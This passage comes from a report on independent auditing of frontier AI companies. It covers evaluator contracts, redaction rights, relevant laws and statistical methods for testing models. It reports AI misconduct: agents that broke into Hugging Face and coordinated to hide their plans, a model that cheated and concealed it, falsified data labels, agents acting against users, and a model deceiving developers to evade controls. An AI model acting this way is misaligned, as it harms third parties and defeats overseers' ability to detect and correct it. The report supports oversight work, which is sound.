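"Non-public" applies to any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Once a snapshot goes on sale, its outputs are no longer non-public, though the tester still needs approval. Results from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version stay confidential for as long as OpenAI keeps that version private, and these are often the most informative results about how dangerous a model could be. Under another, looser excerpt, most confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may freely publish results from the generally available version.

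OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors who depend on such contracts for income still have a reason to want more of them.

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's safety practices. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review would only look for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't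 treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

One of METR's conclusions was favourable to OpenAI. The model sometimes cheated and concealed it, but OpenAI had noticed such incidents and told METR about them. METR found this reassuring because more serious misbehaviour would probably also have come to light. That reasoning relied partly on information only OpenAI could supply, and if METR had drawn an alarming conclusion from the same information, OpenAI could have kept it out of the post. The evaluation's main measurement, the length of task the model can complete, was uncertain for technical reasons unrelated to the contract.

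### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI set the limits on the most prominent outside investigation so far. After it disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it invited Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They had two days on site at first. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They worked from seven questions agreed beforehand.

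The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI confined METR's inquiry to the week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone at the company realising. METR published 91 pages on the week of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole period in less depth, so the public has only the company's account of how the attack began.

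The time limit also led the investigators to rely on AI agents for the analysis. About 1,200 agents had taken part, and the investigators thought it "completely infeasible" to read the records themselves in the time they had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had cooperated in the hacking. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

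The inquiry was still useful, because it revealed how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily, but gave them less access than METR had proposed soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, and wanted outside experts to be able to analyse training data and run the models involved. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the main model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, so there would be many cases to investigate.

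### Anthropic's three tiers

The break-in changed what companies were willing to promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised something similar within days. But on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

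On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had received company hardware, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

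The six evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic is worried about sharing architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company intends to share architectural details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. The evaluators' METR colleagues cannot see their work, even if those colleagues collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR staff outside the six from checking the evidence behind a report that carries METR's name.

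METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says the approval rule is a temporary measure for new partners who are still learning how its models work, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. An evaluator that Anthropic calls independent may therefore still need its permission to publish.

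Anthropic's criteria are that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits these criteria well. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Faculty, another evaluator, fits the criteria less clearly. It belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together.

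Critics object more generally that the company under review picks the reviewer. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) doubts whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a government agency that the bank cannot dismiss, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

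### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate agreement and assesses a separate subject.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed access terms. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests, run after training, detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests were granted and refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices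 and a workspace. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. Under these terms, Transluce could study such a model and report its findings to the board committee, but could not publish them.

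Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour in models, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of the arrangement. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

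Apollo also agreed not to publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, which is reasonable when outsiders are new to a complicated organisation. But staff conversations are most useful when an employee knows something that isn't in the documents, and that is also when Apollo is least able to find other proof.

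METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

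Much of the criticism concerned a promise in September by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz added that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

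Three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's inquiry, and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have an obvious grievance, but they also know better than most people what an outsider would miss. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, and points out that this may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

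OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The agreements give more access than the 2025 contracts did. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access for early 2027, which should make it clearer whether the agreements are a first step or a retreat from the pledge.

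| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who may redact | Who may delay or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company involvement | The tester | The tester or its funders | Nobody | Nobody, but the company can close the account |
| OpenAI's 2025 testing contracts | Tester and OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | OpenAI | OpenAI, by withholding written approval |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, outside the areas that Anthropic keeps closed | METR's donors | Anthropic, in narrow categories that METR can dispute publicly | Anthropic has no veto |
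| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed beforehand; OpenAI rules on further requests | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce can say how they affected its conclusions | OpenAI can ask for delays; results on internal-only models stay private |

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that express how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels rate the audit, not the company, so an audit with a high AAL could find that a company is unsafe.

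At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out material deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

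Nobody has formally rated the 2026 arrangements, but the definitions allow a rough rating. A test from an ordinary account falls outside the scale because frontier AI auditing, by definition, requires non-public information. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1, since METR examined one model and used the company's answers to a questionnaire. The Hugging Face inquiry is harder to place. The investigators saw unusually sensitive records, but these covered only about one week of one incident, and they worked under limits that OpenAI set, so AAL-1 is the safer label.

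Transluce and Apollo will see enough to approach AAL-2 on the subjects they audit, but neither looks at the whole company. Apollo also relies on OpenAI to confirm what employees say, and AAL-2 is supposed to reduce that kind of reliance. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because METR can examine incidents and company practices as well as models, and can publish without permission. The arrangement was only seven weeks old in early December, so its first reports will be better evidence of the level it reaches than the announcement.

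### Control over secrets and control over findings

There are strong reasons to let companies protect secrets. A detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse them, and details of training or computing power could help a rival. Even METR, which had reason to object to the review of its post, calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check that a report reveals no sensitive intellectual property. Companies also share more when they trust that the information will stay private, so evaluators would probably see less if every contract let them publish whatever they saw.

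Control over findings is harder to justify. Suppose that 20% of models have a certain serious fault, and that an auditor finds the fault 70% of the time when it is there and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor can publish freely, a report that mentions no fault lowers the probability of one from 20% to about 7%:

0.20 × 0.30 ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 0.07

If the company quietly removes half of such findings, a report without the fault is more common among faulty models, and the probability is about 14%:

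0.20 × 0.65 ÷ (0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80) ≈ 0.14

If the company removes all of them, the probability stays at 20%, so the reader has learned nothing. The figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Readers who don't know how often a company uses its right to block findings can't tell which case applies, even if the company has never used it. A clause that lets the evaluator announce each redaction therefore helps readers a lot, even if the redaction itself stands.

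An evaluator's findings sometimes overlap with a company's secrets. Evaluators could report that a model misstates its test results in 3% of cases without revealing how the company built it, but explaining why might mean describing a training method that the company regards as its most valuable secret. Reuters' sources say this overlap leads to disputes over redactions.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditing in the usual sense, a problem that better contracts would not solve. Companies do not make standardised claims that someone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. An auditor's verdict is therefore largely a matter of judgment, which others can improve on only if they see the evidence.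 A financial auditor's one-line opinion carries weight because accountants agree on what it means, but AI evaluators have no such agreement yet, so secrecy about the underlying evidence does more harm.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to have someone other than the company judge its redactions. METR did this for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found that the redactions were on balance justified by the reasons Anthropic gave and that the public version marked them accurately. Such a review also needs to cover material the company leaves out without marking a redaction, which did not happen in the next round. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on. Anthropic's report instead relied on summaries of internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether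 leaving out the underlying material was appropriate.

Someone outside the company also has to see the unredacted findings. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to OpenAI's board committee. This is better than giving them only to the managers responsible for the tests, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that in some cases a regulator should get the full report too.

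Changing who pays would reduce the auditor's dependence on the company. METR relies on donors, but donations may not be enough to fund audits of every major developer. Under pooled funding, all developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the auditors, so no company could reward a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment models, along with standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Somebody would need the authority to collect the money, because a company that disliked its auditor could stop paying into a voluntary fund.

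Accreditation would tell readers which auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that has overseen company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Accreditation could become established before anyone knows what good practice is. It could also shut out the university groups and small nonprofits that have produced much of the useful work so far, unless they can still test public products without a certificate. A lighter alternative is for evaluators to publish the conditions they work under in a standard form. Transluce will do this under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

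A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from account bans and legal action. It matters most to testers with no contract, and American law gives them little certainty. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but the policy is written for security flaws, doesn't clearly cover a study of bias or bad medical advice, and doesn't stop a company from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, partly because the main obstacle was companies' control over their own services, not copyright law. The exemption alone would not have helped a researcher whose account had been closed.

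Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to cover only testers who follow established good practice, so that they don't also protect real attackers. But a company can't easily tell researchers from attackers during testing. Registering a study in advance would solve this, but it would also show the company which account to treat carefully, which could spoil a test of what ordinary users get.

### What the law provides after release

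As of December 2026, the laws that matter most to auditors are European and American. They differ mainly in whether they call for an outside check or only for disclosure.

| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit? | What an independent researcher gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Not as a routine; the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts | A public summary of the training data |
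| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, with exceptions | Free access and protection, if the company accepts the application |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force for the largest platforms and search engines | Yes, yearly, of the platform | Non-public data, after vetting |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No, only disclosure | Published safety documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No, only disclosure | Published safety documents |
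| White House accord | Voluntary | Pledged | Nothing directly |

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off, so it has no grace period. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission on request. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer may do this testing itself.

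Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documentation is insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API, or to its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Researchers can't invoke Article 92, but a panel of scientific experts that advises the Commission can send it an alert about a model, and could base one on a well-documented outside finding.

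The Code of Practice gives outsiders more access. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree that after release they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators.

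The Code also contains the clearest safe harbour in any of these texts. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use findings as a threat, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk. By comparison, the excerpts from OpenAI's 2025 contracts set no deadline for OpenAI to approve publication.

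The Code's promise seems to protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted, not everyone with an account. It covers the Act's systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control, so an auditor studying whether a chatbot treats job applicants fairly would probably have to rely on another agreement or law.

The Digital Services Act places its strongest duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. Under Article 40, researchers can apply through a national regulator for non-public data from these services to study systemic risks. This route opened fully in October 2025. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform that objects on grounds of security or trade secrets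 has to propose another way of providing the data. A researcher might use Article 40 to study how answers from the chatbot Grok spread on X, a designated platform. Article 40 doesn't cover a chatbot outside any designated service, however many people use it, so researchers first need to check the Commission's list of designated services.

The same law requires designated companies to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet its duties. The company picks the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it related services in the previous year and can't serve for more than ten years in a row. The company may remove confidential information from the public report, but must give regulators the full version and its reasons for the removals. This resembles the redaction review that AI evaluators want, but the audit covers the platform's conduct and could be thorough without testing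 any AI model.

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law allows a company to involve none. Developers must describe and justify their redactions where they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

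The most useful part of California's SB 53 for outside auditors may be its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an auditor shows that a published safety claim is false, the state's attorney general can act on that evidence, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a danger, but it isn't clear that it protects an outside evaluator who works in the company's offices for a different employer.

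New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53 and also does not require an outside audit. It requires companies to report safety incidents faster than SB 53 does, within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary federal agreement, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited the accord when they announced their embedded evaluators, but their arrangements differ so much that the pledge clearly gives companies wide discretion. An evaluator with a narrow scope and no right to publish without approval might satisfy it.

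Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wants to make incident reporting mandatory nationally, and complained after the Hugging Face break-in that it was still voluntary. Federal law does not require it, but California's SB 53 requires a company to report a model that deceives its developer to get past controls, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the break-in meets that standard. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state will be able to demand internal records through the court, whereas METR's investigators had to accept the limits that OpenAI set.

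## Running the tests and judging the numbers

An auditor can start testing once they have a claim to check, a fixed version of the model and enough access. A sensible order is to reproduce the developer's published score, repeat the test with questions the model can't have seen, test long conversations, and then run the same tests on the previous model. Judging the results takes more care than running the tests, because some published differences between models are small enough to be due to chance, and a model may have cheated or suspected that it was being tested.

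### Reproducing the published score

The first run should copy the developer's settings, even if the auditor thinks they are unfair. If it reproduces the published score, the auditor can then change one setting at a time to see which ones affect the score.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, 99.9% and 62.7%, came from different harnesses and also from different effort settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full set:

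| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The effort setting greatly changes the score without the adapter but hardly changes it with the adapter, so an auditor who ran the standard harness at medium effort would get 38.6% and might accuse OpenAI of inventing 61 points. OpenAI had already seen the harness make a large difference with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, turning on retained reasoning and compression raised that model's score on the public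 puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which is the right approach when a score depends so much on the harness.

The scoring rule can also cause a mismatch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians. That figure includes a penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because graders tend to reward long answers. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so

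68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 ≈ 64.7

An auditor who left out the penalty would get 68.2 and might think OpenAI had understated its own result. Developers can also make mistakes. On September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after launch, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs.

Tests of agents also need a cap on computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its blog that raising this cap changes both the measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move. If the developer doesn't publish its cap, the auditor can test at two or three caps and report all the results.

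### Fresh questions

A reproduced score may still reflect memorised answers, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. To avoid this, auditors can test the same skill with questions written after the model's training or kept private. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMEval-Fair*, drawing an unseen set for each run from a private bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions. Over 30 months and nearly 60 models, they found contamination that fixed benchmarks had missed.

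Few auditors have 220,000 questions, but a few hundred new ones can be enough to detect a large effect. A model may do worse on the new questions because it memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder. Testing a second model, whose training ended before the old benchmark came out, helps separate these explanations. Suppose the audited model gets 90% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, while the second model gets 70% and 66%. The second model can't have memorised the old questions, so its 4-point drop suggests the new ones are harder. About 8 of the audited model's 12 lost points may therefore be due to memorisation.

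This assumes the extra difficulty affects both models equally. It also needs more questions than people expect. With 500 in each set, the 95% margin on those 8 points is about 7 points either way. The auditor should use the new questions for only one run, because the company will then have a copy in its logs.

### Conversations with a simulated user

Some failures appear only after many messages. A fixed script tests these poorly, since the scripted user carries on as before whatever the chatbot has replied. In a simulated-user test, a second language model plays the person and responds to what the chatbot actually wrote. The auditor works in this order:

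1. Write a profile of the person, covering age, situation, what they want and how they write.
2. Give the simulating model the profile and a fixed first message.
3. Let the conversation run for a set number of turns, and repeat it many times for each profile.
4. Score every reply against a standard written beforehand.

OpenAI tests its models this way on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and reports the share of replies that comply with its policies. The share of replies can make a product look safer than the share of conversations would. If 98% of replies comply and a conversation has 20 of them, about a third of conversations contain at least one violation:

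1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The calculation treats the replies as independent, but violations probably cluster in a few bad conversations, which lowers the figure. The auditor should therefore count conversations directly. A similar problem arises when an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan, a security testing company, measured how often hidden instructions in web pages or files could redirect a model. OpenAI's card gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed as 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for a single attempt would be much smaller, so a report that gives either rate has to state the number of attempts.

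The simulated user is the weak point of the method. It may write in a way no distressed person would, or escalate faster with one chatbot than with another. An auditor can have clinicians read a sample and compare it with real conversations. OpenAI ran a similar check on coding sessions with simulated tools. It showed a judging model the real session and the simulated one, and the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time.

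OpenAI also builds these tests from cases its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. An outsider's test of difficult profiles has the same limitation. It can show that one model handles such people worse than another, but not how often models handle members of the public badly.

### The previous model, on the same day

To find out whether a release made something worse, the auditor needs to run the old model too. Its published scores may not be comparable, because developers change their graders, policies and test sets. OpenAI warns readers not to compare most scores across system cards. Running both models on the same day, with the same prompts, harness and judge, removes these differences. Alternating between the two models also ensures that an hour of bad service affects both.

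OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation as it was up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the models were equally prone to it, the 107 flags should split about evenly, with a standard deviation of about 5. Astra's 34 is nearly four standard deviations below the expected 53.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Any fault in the monitor would still affect the result.

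The number of separate tasks limits a comparison as much as the number of runs does. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of ten long hacking scenarios. More runs would measure performance on those ten more precisely, but would show little about how the models would do on other scenarios. If the developer has already retired the old model, the auditor can at least rescore its saved answers with the current judge.

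### Scoring by another model

Two clinicians can read a few hundred conversations, but not tens of thousands, so auditors often use a language model as a judge. The judge can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes. Auditors estimate both by having people label a sample that the judge has also scored.

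Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of 1,000 conversations. The flags include real failures that it caught and harmless conversations that it misread:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 8.2%

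| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| Harmless | 46 | 872 | 918 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

So 46 of the 120 flags are false alarms, because harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones that even a 5% error rate on them produces many. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

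*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low above that point. For this judge the crossover is at 33%. Safety failures are usually rarer than that, so the raw figure from a judge of this quality will tend to overstate them.

The corrected figure has its own uncertainty, part of it from the sample that people labelled. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

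[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In this formula, p is the observed rate among n conversations, t is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of examples that people have labelled harmful and harmless. With 1,000 conversations and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the 8.2% estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 5.2 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. This calculation leaves out a further adjustment for small samples that Lee and colleagues add. Judging an unlimited number of conversations would only reduce the margin to 4.6 points, because most of the uncertainty is about how often the judge mislabels harmless answers as harmful.

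The clinicians would therefore do better to label more harmless conversations. A random sample of 200 would contain about 16 harmful and 184 harmless ones, and would give a margin of 4.4 points for the same amount of reading. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

A judge with a 5% false alarm rate can't measure how often a rare failure occurs. If it flags 4% of conversations, the formula that corrects for judge errors gives a true rate of −1.2%, which means the real rate is too low for this judge to detect. Auditors can instead use the judge as a filter and have people read everything it flags, plus a sample of what it passes.

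When an auditor compares two models, the judge may be more accurate on one than the other. Suppose each model fails 8% of the time, but the newer one writes long, hedged answers that the judge wrongly flags more often, so the judge's specificity is 0.95 on the old model and 0.92 on the new one. The judge flags 11.8% of the old model's conversations and 14.6% of the new one's. If the auditor corrects both rates with the old model's figures, the new model appears to fail 11.2% of the time, and the audit reports a regression that didn't happen. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one calibration between models without a justification, and warns that a small leftover bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models.

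Reports often give the judge's agreement with people as a single percentage. Zhang and colleagues report 90% for theirs, which may be fine for exam questions but would be weak evidence that a judge can detect a rare failure. If 8% of conversations are harmful, a judge that passes every conversation agrees with people 92% of the time.

### How many runs are enough

If a model fails all ten runs of a test, the 95% interval for its failure rate is about 69% to 100%, because a model with a 69% failure rate would still fail ten times in a row about one time in 40. Ten runs are enough to show that a serious fault is common, but too few to show whether an update has reduced its rate from 95% to 80%.

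Rare failures need far more runs. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

If a model has no failures in n runs, an auditor can rule out failure rates above about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. An auditor who saw one failure in 3,000 runs could not support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 1,000", even though the observed rate is only a third of that.

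Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra, summarised in OpenAI's card, used suitable sample sizes. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a confidence interval of about 0.10% to 0.27%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, an interval of about 27% to 46%. A hundred runs were enough for the older model because its rate was so high, but would probably have caught no falsification by Astra. In 20,000 more runs, the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no labels, which puts its rate in that situation below about 0.015%.

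These calculations apply only to situations like the ones tested, so three thousand clean runs of one prompt are strong evidence about that prompt but not about very different ones. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough and spends the remaining effort where estimates are still uncertain. But stopping whenever the result looks good turns lucky streaks into findings, so an auditor should write down the stopping rule before the first run.

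### AISI's comparison of three OpenAI models

AISI published a comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on September 28, 2026. AISI gave the models difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and checked whether they attacked targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet, so no real system was at risk. OpenAI's anti-hacking filters were switched off.

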